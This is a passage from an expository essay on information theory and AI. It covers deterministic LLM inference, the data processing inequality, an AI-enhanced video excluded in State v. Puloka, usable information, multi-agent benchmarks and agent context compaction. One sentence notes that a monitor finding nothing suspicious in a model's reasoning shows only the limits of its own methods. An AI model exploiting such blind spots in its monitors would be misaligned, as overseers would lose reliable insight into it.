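Even with everything in place, most servers don't give exactly the same result twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, the result is 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced most of the variation to the number of users. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch's size. One person's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was, which their transcript doesn't show.

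The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with randomness switched off so that the model always picked the token with the highest score. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". After the company replaced the parts of the software that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

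Rounding causes much more trouble when someone regenerates a text than when someone feeds a stored text back through the model. In a regenerated text, one different token changes the input to every later step. If each token had a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a passage of 100 tokens would match throughout only 13% of the time. Feeding in the stored tokens gives the model the right input at every position, so the activations will usually differ only by rounding errors, which can be very small. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 graphics chips matched bit for bit. Scores from an H100 and the older A100 differed by about one part in ten million.

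Exact matches are more useful when a checker has to prove that nobody changed anything, because even a tiny difference then needs an explanation. Qin and colleagues tested whether current software can produce exact matches. They had a model write an answer token by token, fed the same tokens into a separate copy of the system, and compared the next-token scores at 384 positions. The table shows how many matched exactly. vLLM and SGLang are widely used model-serving programs, and FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative ways to do part of the calculation.

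| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Modes that make answers independent of batch size don't always make the results of rereading text match those of writing it, because the software may add numbers in a different order when it processes many tokens at once. A mismatch can be as small as one bit in one score, so the low match rates don't mean that the recomputed activations are useless. Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system that fixes the order of operations in advance, and used proof-checking software to prove that its results don't depend on how the server schedules its work. With Vosti,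 rereading matched writing in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Another remedy is to round less. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) presents a method that stores the weights as 16-bit numbers but does all calculations with 32 bits.

The slowdown from determinism has shrunk quickly. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism slowed all the others in its batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of standard software,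 compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes (*Detent*, 2026). They noticed that much of the fast code already gives the same results for any batch size, so they only had to hold constant the few values that the software uses to choose between pieces of code.

These results support the view in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that the obstacles to exactly reproducing large models' results are tractable engineering problems, not fundamental limits. Solving these problems cannot help an operator who has deleted the reasoning tokens or the weights.

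### Filling gaps from general knowledge

Software can turn a blurred photo of a face into a sharp one by adding eyelashes and skin texture that fit the blur. It has learned what faces usually look like from a huge number of other pictures. The added details come from those pictures, so they can't help distinguish two faces that would have produced the same blurred photo.

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) describe image restoration as a Markov chain from the true image to the recorded one to the restored one. No restoration method can therefore reduce the uncertainty that remains about the true image given the recorded one. They also prove that the errors of a perfectly realistic restoration have at least twice this uncertainty.

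Making a restored picture look realistic can make it less accurate. Suppose a pixel's true brightness, measured from its average, follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 across pictures, and the camera adds random bell-curve noise that also has a variance of 1. The best estimate of the true brightness is half the recorded value, and its error has a variance of 1/2. But the estimates themselves also have a variance of only 1/2, so the restored pictures look flatter than real ones. Adding random variation with a variance of 1/2 would make them look real, but because this variation is unrelated to the scene, it would double the variance of the error from 1/2 to 1.

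The same happens with written explanations. In the shop where always answering "damage" is right 90% of the time, a program could instead give each reason as often as it occurs. Its explanations would look more like real records, but the program would be right only about 81% of the time.

A restored photo may still help someone who can't picture what a blurred shape is likely to be, but viewers may mistake the typical details it adds for observed ones. *HalluGen* (2025) reports that restoration models still produce plausible but incorrect content that is hard to detect, and that experts often disagree when labeling it.

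In 2024, a court in Washington State had to decide whether a jury could see such a restoration. In State v. Puloka, prosecutors charged a man with murdering three people outside a sports bar in 2021. The defence argued self-defence, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurry video of the shooting on a phone. The defence hired a filmmaker, who sharpened it with the commercial program Topaz Video AI and processed it further with an Adobe program.

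Resch describes the hearing in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. A forensic video analyst testified for the state that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so roughly 15 of every 16 did not come from the camera. The analyst added that the program had removed information that was in the original. The filmmaker did not know what videos the program's developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI.

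On March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video, saying that it "does not show with integrity what actually happened". Washington courts apply the Frye standard, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant field. The judge decided that this field was forensic video analysis, and that its practitioners had not reviewed or accepted the program and could not reproduce its results. *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists two further grounds for the ruling, that the video was not reliable enough to help the jury and that arguing over how the program worked could turn into a time-consuming trial within the trial.

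The trial went ahead with the original video. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the judge sentenced him to life without parole the following month. Resch reports that no appellate court has reversed the ruling on the video.

Most of the judge's objections were to this particular program, and a developer could answer them by publishing the method and letting forensic analysts test it. The data processing inequality would still apply, as it does to the older resizing methods that forensic analysts accept, which calculate each new pixel from its neighbours by a published formula. These methods also add no information about the shooting, but they leave a blurred face blurred, so jurors can see how little the camera recorded.

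Video enhancement can legitimately combine several frames to bring out details that no single frame shows, because all of those frames are part of the record. It could add evidence about the shooting only by using another source from that night, such as a second bystander's phone.

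## Can more analysis of the same log reveal something new?

Yes, and it often does. The data processing inequality limits what the best possible reader could learn from a log, but real readers rarely come close to that limit. A better program or a faster computer can find facts that were in the log all along.

The strongest objection to everyday uses of the theorem is that Shannon's measure ignores how much computation a reader needs. By that measure, a log contains a fact if a reader with unlimited computing power could work it out, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe. An analysis may therefore add no information to a log even though nobody could have used the log without it.

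### An encrypted log

Suppose the shop encrypts a long log whose contents have an entropy of a million bits, using a secret key of 256 random bits. Anyone with both the encrypted log and the key can read the contents. Someone with only the encrypted log is therefore missing at most the key:

H(M|C) ≤ H(K) = 256 bits,

where M is the contents, C the encrypted log and K the key. The encrypted log thus holds at least 999,744 of the million bits. A reader with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, roughly 10⁷⁷, and keep the results that look like a refund log. No real computer could finish the search, so to any actual reader without the key the file is useless.

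For someone who already has the encrypted log, a 256-bit key adds at most 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure. In practice, the key lets them read the whole log, which they couldn't read at all without it.

This depends on the key being much shorter than the log. If the shop used a single-use random key as long as the log, the encrypted log would hold no information about the original, and unlimited computation wouldn't help. The refund codes that the shop reassigned at random every morning worked the same way. Most everyday encryption relies on short keys, so it protects a message only because attackers have limited computing power.

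### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. The reader assigns a probability to every possible answer. The penalty is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the reader assigned to the true answer, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty.

Let V be the set of methods that the reader is able to use. H_V(X|L) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves with the log, and H_V(X) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

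I_V(L → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|L).

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the log, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for individual cases, which can be negative, meaning that the reader would have done better without the input.

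Processing can increase usable information. Suppose the refund agent's log has two columns, each containing a 0 or a 1, and the reader can use only one column. The left digit is random. The right digit matches it if the agent approved the request and differs if the agent refused. Whatever the outcome, each digit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the usable information about the outcome is 0 bits. A program that compares the columns and writes the outcome in the left one raises the usable information to 1 bit. The mutual information between the log and the outcome is 1 bit both before and after.

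Processing can increase usable information only for readers who could not have done it themselves. The proof by imitation assumes that whoever has the original record can run the processing step, but a reader who can use only one column can't run a program that compares two. If every method in V could begin by running the program, imitation would work and the program could not increase the usable information.

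Shannon's limit still applies to these readers as long as they know how common each answer is, so that H_V(X) = H(X). Usable information then cannot exceed mutual information.

Xu and colleagues say their measure violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says the same effect doesn't violate it, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The second description is less likely to mislead, since the inequality is about mutual information, which processing doesn't increase.

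How much of a log counts as usable depends heavily on the choice of V. Xu and colleagues' main example is RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. The private key follows mathematically from the public one, so a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message without being given the private key. For V, Xu and colleagues take a class of programs that process ordinary language, which can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text and much more after decryption. If V were instead all programs that run in under a second, it would include one with the shop's private key written into it. The encrypted log would then count as fully usable, because the definition uses the best program in V even if nobody could find it.

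Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in general terms in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, pointing out that the measure limits how long a method may run but ignores how long it takes to find the method. For an investigator, V should contain only methods they could come up with.

### Learning from computation alone

Finzi and colleagues describe three apparent paradoxes in information theory. One is that processing by fixed rules can't increase information, yet people seem to gain a great deal from it. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. The rules and training method fit in a short program, and by Shannon's measure AlphaZero gained almost no information, yet what it learned takes up megabytes.

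Their explanation is that Shannon's measure has no place for the cost of computation. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data D and runs within a time limit T. Each program has a total cost in bits, which is its own length plus the average number of bits still needed to specify the data. If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

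epiplexity = |P*|,

time-bounded entropy = E[log₂(1/P*(D))],

where |P*| is the program's length and E stands for the average. Epiplexity measures the patterns the observer has to learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random afterwards. A long series of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can state that all sequences are equally likely. It has high entropy, because the program can't predict any toss.

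In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They tested three of the 256 possible rules. For each, they applied the rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the final row from the starting row.

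| Rule | How training went | Structure learned (epiplexity) | Apparent randomness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reached the best possible predictions | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | low | high |
| 54 | kept improving slowly | high | medium |

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the row has moved 48 places, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models found no pattern. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide, and a model can learn some of their behaviour.

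In all three cases, the starting row determines the final row. A log containing the starting row and the rule therefore contains all the information in the final row, in Shannon's sense. An ordinary program can calculate the final row almost instantly, in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The models failed on rule 30 because they had to predict the result directly instead of calculating it step by step. We can therefore learn something from their failure about models used this way, but very little about what the log contains.

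With logs, it is usually harder to infer a cause from its result than to predict the result from the cause. Finzi and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of rows separated by eight steps of rule 30. The model predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but it reconstructed the earlier row from the later one less accurately than the data allowed. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the amount of information a model can use can differ between them.

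More analysis does not let a system recover a particular event that its log omits. What AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules, so enough computation can produce it, but no amount of practice would reveal which move a stranger played yesterday in an unrecorded game.

### Where does a useful processing step come from?

The theorem created a puzzle for researchers who study language models. BERT, a 2018 model, turns each sentence into long lists of numbers called representations. Researchers train small programs called probes to read grammatical properties from these numbers. Because BERT computes a representation from the sentence alone, the representation can't hold more information about grammar than the sentence does. Under mild conditions it holds the same amount, so there seems to be nothing for a probe to measure.

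Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that mutual information describes a reader who already knows the true probabilities, but a probe has to learn them from a limited number of examples. They instead measure how much a reader's predictions improve given the reader's current beliefs, and show that processing can increase this quantity.

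Evidence can also make such a reader worse off. In one of their examples, the reader believes that two unrelated things tend to match. Suppose the two things are fair coins and the reader gives a match a probability of 2/3. The average penalty for predicting one coin from the other is then about 1.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring the other coin.

The same happened in Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments on labelling parts of speech and grammatical links. When training examples were scarce, probes using BERT's representations did worse than a simple baseline because they picked up accidental patterns. With plenty of English data, representations from ALBERT, a related model, were the most useful of those tested. They prove that their measure approaches Shannon's as the data grow without limit, if the reader's assumptions allow for the true probabilities.

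In a blog post, Lydia Nottingham accepts these facts but argues that the missing information enters through the choice of processing function. According to the post, the proof by Pimentel and Cotterell uses a function that subtracts the true average from each number in a dataset, although the reader doesn't know this average. BERT likewise learned from an enormous amount of text that never appears in the equations.

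After an average has been subtracted from a set of data, anyone who has one of the numbers from both before and after the subtraction can work out the average from the difference. The average is side information, so the processed data depend on something besides the original data, and the Markov chain that the data processing inequality requires does not hold.

Training gave BERT general knowledge of English, which came from outside the sentence. But BERT would have the same knowledge if someone had written a different sentence, so that knowledge can't add information about which sentence they wrote. It can only help a probe use what the sentence contains.

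The reply doesn't work for RSA. Nottingham argues that someone who breaks a code by trying every possibility needs outside knowledge of the language to recognise the right text among the gibberish. This is true for the shop's 256-bit secret key, but a reader can find an RSA private key by splitting one large public number into its prime factors, and can check the factors by multiplying them. This takes a general method and a great deal of computing time, but no further facts about this message or its language.

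An analysis tool can be tested for side information in the same way, by asking whether the tool would have been the same if something else had happened. A grammar model or a factoring program would have been the same, but a program that somebody adjusted after talking to the customer might not have been.

### How can deduction be informative?

Philosophers have a related puzzle about logic. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true, so the conclusion rules out no possibility that the premises haven't already ruled out. If information consists of ruling out possibilities, deduction never provides new information. Yet people learn from proofs. In the 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

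Suppose a log shows that a customer's request arrived at 00:30 Greenwich time on 31 March, and that the agent refused it as late. The deadline under the shop's rules was midnight New York time at the end of 30 March. An auditor reads both facts and sees nothing wrong. A week later, the auditor converts the time and finds that the request arrived at 20:30 on 30 March in New York, three and a half hours before the deadline. The auditor needed no new evidence to find the mistake, because the log and the rules already implied that the request was on time.

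Hintikka solved this by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the possibilities that are consistent with what we know. Surface information also counts contradictory possibilities, as long as an analysis of limited complexity hasn't exposed the contradiction. Deduction leaves depth information unchanged but can increase surface information by exposing contradictions. In the auditor's case, "the request was late" counted as a possibility until somebody did the conversion and exposed the contradiction.

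Hintikka measured the complexity of an analysis by how many individuals it has to consider in relation to one another. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that this measure makes the logic of "and", "or" and "not" uninformative. Yet no known method quickly solves all large problems in that logic. Usable information avoids this objection because V can be limited by computing time, whatever kind of reasoning the problem requires. How informative a proof is then depends on the reader's limit.

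### One agent or several?

A current dispute about AI agents centres on the difference between the information a text contains and the information a reader can use. Tran and Kiela argue that a single model should do at least as well as a team, but their argument requires the single model to make perfect use of its context.

Their experiments also covered larger budgets and kinds of team other than the sequential one. In a debating team, two members answer separately and criticise each other's answers before the system gives a final answer. The table shows the average percentage of right answers at equal budgets.

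| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single model has the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount that exception because neither the single model nor the teams produce useful reasoning with so few tokens. At the largest budgets, the single model leads the debating team by less than one percentage point.

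They also corrupted the models' input text. The single model did better than the sequential team with 30% of the tokens masked, but worse with 70% masked. The change was clearer when they replaced tokens with random ones. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, but the single model stayed ahead.

Some of the single model's mistakes are clear examples of unused information. Tran and Kiela looked at 72 questions that the sequential team got right and a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. In nine, the single model wrote the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one. The team's reasoning also contained the right answer in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right.

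Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reply that the single model uses its context less effectively as the context grows. They assign a step that fails with probability ε a penalty of g = −ln(1 − ε). If steps fail independently, the sum of these penalties is the negative logarithm of the probability that every step succeeds.

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context, and each token raises the cost of a step by λ. The extra cost then grows with the square of the number of steps, because there are more steps and the later ones are less reliable. A team can give each step to a fresh agent, which starts from a note of s tokens. Each handoff has a cost h for whatever the note leaves out, so the total cost of handoffs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Splitting the work is better when the number of steps exceeds

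2(h + λs)/(λk).

With illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, this is 21.5, so splitting is better from 22 steps on. If λ is zero, a longer context does no harm, so splitting is never better. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion for a model that uses its context perfectly.

Anchan and Sen tested their account on a bookkeeping task with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to keep a running balance through a series of transactions, each about 400 tokens long. Some transactions released or reversed an amount from three to twelve steps earlier, identified only by a code. The single agent kept everything in one conversation. The split system started a fresh agent every five transactions and gave it a short note listing the balance, the amounts on hold and the latest transactions.

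The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this curve and a separate measurement of how much handoffs reduce accuracy to calculate that splitting the work should start to outperform the single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three depths. The table shows the percentage of ledgers in which the system handled every transaction correctly, ignoring percentage fees, and carried the correct balance forward in every note.

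| Transactions | Single, predicted | Single, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The split system also reached the right final balance more often, in 64% of ledgers versus 49% at depth 20, 18% versus 4% at depth 50, and 10% versus none at depth 100.

The experiment supports the claim that splitting helps on long tasks, but it doesn't test the crossover. The shallowest depth was 20, and the uncertainty range for the crossover ran from 6 to 27. The two systems had the same token limit for each step, but the split system wrote about twice as many tokens at depth 20 because of its notes. At depth 100, they wrote nearly the same number, but the single agent read about ten times as many because it reread its growing context at every step. The experiment used one fairly small model, and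 Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis only after all the runs were complete.

The results are consistent with the theorem, because the notes contained less information than the full list of transactions but were easier to use. At depth 100, the single agent had every transaction in its context, and a few lines of code could have calculated the balance exactly, but the agent failed on all 100 ledgers. A single agent can also get the benefit of notes by clearing its context and continuing from its own note, though the note may leave out something it needs later.

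*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the effect of communication from that of extra computation. If all agents have the same context, the theorem implies that they can't add information by talking to each other. They may still do better, because a model with limited computing power can benefit from more work on the same text. Agents can do that work through discussion, or a single model can answer several times and take a vote. In nine published studies, *PACE* found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a result for repeated answers. In 53 of them, the team did no better than the repeated answers.

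Communication can add information when agents hold different evidence, but only if they share that evidence and use what they receive. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents with different parts of the evidence debated four-option multiple-choice questions. They did worse than agents who received messages with unrelated content, and worse than random guessing.

### Telling absent information from unextracted information

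A reader may fail to find an answer that a log contains, and a better reader might then succeed. If the log doesn't contain the answer, only another source can help.

To find out whether a log contains relevant information, an operator can collect past cases in which the truth is known, train a program to answer from the log, and test it on cases it hasn't seen. If the program does reliably better than guesses made without the log, then the log does contain relevant information. Xu and colleagues show that if the methods in V aren't too complex, such a sample gives a good estimate of the usable information, with an error that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. If the program fails, that shows only that its own methods don't work. Likewise, when a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and finds nothing suspicious, that shows only that the monitor's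 own methods detected nothing.

To show that information is absent from a log, a developer has to look at how the system made the log. The developer can run the logging code on two invented cases that differ only in the answer to the question. If both cases produce the same log, as a final sale and suspected fraud do for the refund agent, the log doesn't contain the answer. A log can also be too small to contain the answer, as when it always compresses to 1,000 bits or fewer but the question has 5,000 bits of uncertainty.

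Another approach is to give the reader more computing power and see whether its answers improve. Finzi and colleagues tested this by applying four steps of rule 30 to rows of 32 cells and training a model to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. As training continued, the model's remaining uncertainty fell to one bit per hidden cell and stopped there. The computing power needed to reach this point grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Before that point, the model's errors came partly from missing information and partly from information it hadn't yet learned to use.

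An observer who doesn't know how many cells were hidden, though, could mistake a temporary halt for the final limit. In another experiment, with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows before giving the final one. With little computing power, these models did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, they suddenly did much better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step.

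For some logs, no practical test of the contents can show whether they hold any information about the system. Cryptographers design ciphers so that no efficient program can tell encrypted text from random bits. An encrypted log may therefore contain a complete account of what a system did, even though it looks like a file of random bits, which would contain none. An investigator who finds a file that looks random would have to find out which program wrote it and whether anyone still has the key.

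## What does an AI agent lose when it summarises its own history?

An AI agent that works for hours produces more text than its language model can read at once. When the text gets too long, most agents replace it with a summary and continue from there, a step developers call context compaction. The agent can no longer see anything the summary leaves out, even though the full text often remains on disk.

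### How compaction works

Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at one time. An agent's working context has to fit inside this window. The working context contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every tool call, such as the contents of files.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, summarises its own history. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an error in a program. It opens the file, finds the fault on line 42, changes the line and runs the program's tests. The tests print so much text that the working context passes a threshold somewhat below its limit. Codex then sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary replaces the conversation, so from then on the model receives only the summary and whatever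 happens next. If the summary leaves out which tests failed, the agent may never fix the bug.

When the context fills up again, Codex summarises the old summary together with the newer messages, so details can disappear over several rounds. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Summarising is also the default in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and Google, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding sessions with Claude and Codex, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. The simplest alternative to summarising is to delete some messages by a fixed rule, such as deleting all old tool results.

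Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they replace. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four open models histories of different lengths to summarise. The average summary had 981 tokens for a history of about 2,000 tokens (48% of the original) and 3,015 tokens for one of about 98,000 (3%). An agent whose history has grown 48 times longer will therefore typically continue from a summary only three times as long. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference. Ten summaries of the same history also varied in length and content, usually more for long histories than for short ones. These percentages don't measure how much information is kept, since one sentence can replace a thousand lines of test results.

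Many agents keep the full transcript in storage. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Hermes ends the session at each compaction instead of rewriting the transcript, so it never destroys any history. The summary R lacks I(X;L|R) bits of the information that the full transcript L contains about a fact X. An investigator who opens the transcript can still get those bits, and so can an agent with a tool for reading it. An agent without such a tool must work from the summary, so its answers about its own past can be worse than the stored record would allow.

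Agents could instead write a fresh summary from the full transcript whenever they need one, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token transcript would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's July 2026 prices and take about 26 minutes to write.

### Summarising before the question arrives

An agent has to write its summary before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game in which an opponent chooses the history and the agent writes a summary of at most B bits. The agent then receives a question and has to answer it from the summary alone.

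Computer scientists have long studied a problem with the same structure. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. She can send him only one message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with at most a given error rate.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the size of the smallest adequate summary for the same data, questions and error rate. Alice's procedure for writing messages also works for writing summaries, and Bob's procedure for answering from a message also works for answering from a summary. Any solution to one problem therefore solves the other, with the same number of bits and the same errors. This means designers of agents can apply limits that mathematicians have already proved for Alice and Bob.

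The length a summary needs depends on the question it must answer, as with the record of a thousand coin tosses. If the refund agent has decided 1,000 requests, each equally likely to end in approval or refusal, 10 bits are enough to record the number of approvals, but a summary that must always give the right answer about any single request needs 1,000 bits. If wrong answers are acceptable 10% of the time, the summary still needs at least 531 bits, because Fano's inequality allows at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remain per request on average.

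In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, an agent lists the outside software packages that a project uses. A user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could consist of any single package, so the agent's summary has to give the right answer for every possible package. Anyone with such a summary could ask about each package in turn and recover the agent's original list. The summary therefore has to contain the whole original list in some form, and when the project uses only a small fraction of all possible packages, it can't be much shorter than that list.

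These minimum sizes apply however powerful the reader is, because no reader can tell apart two histories with the same summary, as Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM*. A summary of the minimum size may still be too hard for a language model to write or to use. The theorem assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't read the summary. Someone who has can deliberately ask about whatever it leaves out.

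An agent can shorten its history by selecting items to keep unchanged or by writing new text. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that writing new text sometimes needs less space. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent will have to state exactly which ones its history contains. It can write a checklist with one bit for each possible item, which always takes 1,024 bits.

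An agent that can only select items needs up to 10,240 bits. It needs a different selection for each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible histories. There are exactly 2¹⁰²⁴ possible selections, so it has to use all of them, including the one that contains all 1,024 items. In general, the gap is a factor of log₂ n for n possible items.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of items, used only to check whether a given item belongs to the set. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program applies several fixed formulas to it. Each formula gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1.

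To check an item later, the program calculates its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the item isn't in the set, so a Bloom filter never misses an item that is. If all are 1, the program answers "yes", which is occasionally wrong because other items may have set the same bits.

For N items and a rate ε of false positives, it needs about

1.44 · N · log₂(1/ε) bits.

With 15,000 items and 1% false positives, that is 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 144,000 bits. This is 18 kilobytes, or less than 10 bits per item, however long the items are. Any method that never misses an item needs at least about 12.5 kilobytes to guarantee the same rate of false positives. The filter saves so much space because it can only be used to check whether an item was added. It can't be used, for instance, to list the items in the order the program added them.

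Tirmazi and colleagues used Bloom filters as a benchmark for Anthropic's commercial compaction service for developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They put 15,000 web addresses into a conversation, which took about 500,000 tokens. They told the model that it would later have to say whether given addresses had been on the list, and asked it to write the summary in whatever format would minimise errors. They then tested it on 100 addresses from the list and 100 others from the same public dataset, asking about each address in a separate request with only the summary as context. They ran the test three times with different addresses, and once more with the full list in the context.

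The table compares their results with the error rates that the formulas predict for Bloom filters.

| What the model or filter had | Size (kilobits) | Listed addresses missed | Other addresses accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, run 1 | 14.3 | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Summary, run 2 | 13.6 | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Summary, run 3 | 14.8 | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Full list | 7,280 | 4% | 0% | 2% |
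| Bloom filter, same size as run 1 | 14.3 | 0% | 63% | 32% |
| Bloom filter, 18 kilobytes | 144 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |

The model did no better than a coin toss with the summaries, but it was wrong only 2% of the time with the full list. It could therefore answer such questions, and its errors with the summaries occurred because compaction had removed information it needed.

The summaries described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, for example, and many sites about Montreal and hockey. The model then planned to guess whether an address was on the list by whether it looked typical. But the addresses that weren't on the list came from the same dataset, so they looked just as typical. The description might have helped to tell the list from a random sample of the web, but it held almost no information about which addresses from this dataset were on it.

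The shortness of the summaries explains only part of the problem, since a Bloom filter of the same size would have reduced the error rate to about a third. But building the filter requires calculating thousands of positions, which a program can do but a model that can only write text may not manage. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving agents a tool that maintains such a filter outside the context. An agent that can save files could instead write the list to a file and search it. The researchers note that they tested one service with one model on one kind of question, and that other models or instructions may do better.

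### When the work is saved elsewhere

Most tasks don't require an agent to remember 15,000 arbitrary items. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of summarising on 200 more ordinary tasks, mostly web searches and software repairs, that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model shorten the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

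Later interruptions did more harm in web searches but less in coding. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished. In the last two columns, the agent had neither the history nor a summary.

| Interrupted at | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, edited files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
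| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A coding agent's edits stay in the files, where it can reread them, so they are side information that doesn't depend on the summary. At the last interruption, an agent that kept its edited files but forgot everything else finished 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% if it had to start again from the original files in the few steps left. A search agent has no such side information, because its findings exist only in its history.

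After an interruption, the test allowed the agent only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so an agent that took a detour could run out of actions and fail. Some runs would probably have failed this way even with the full history.

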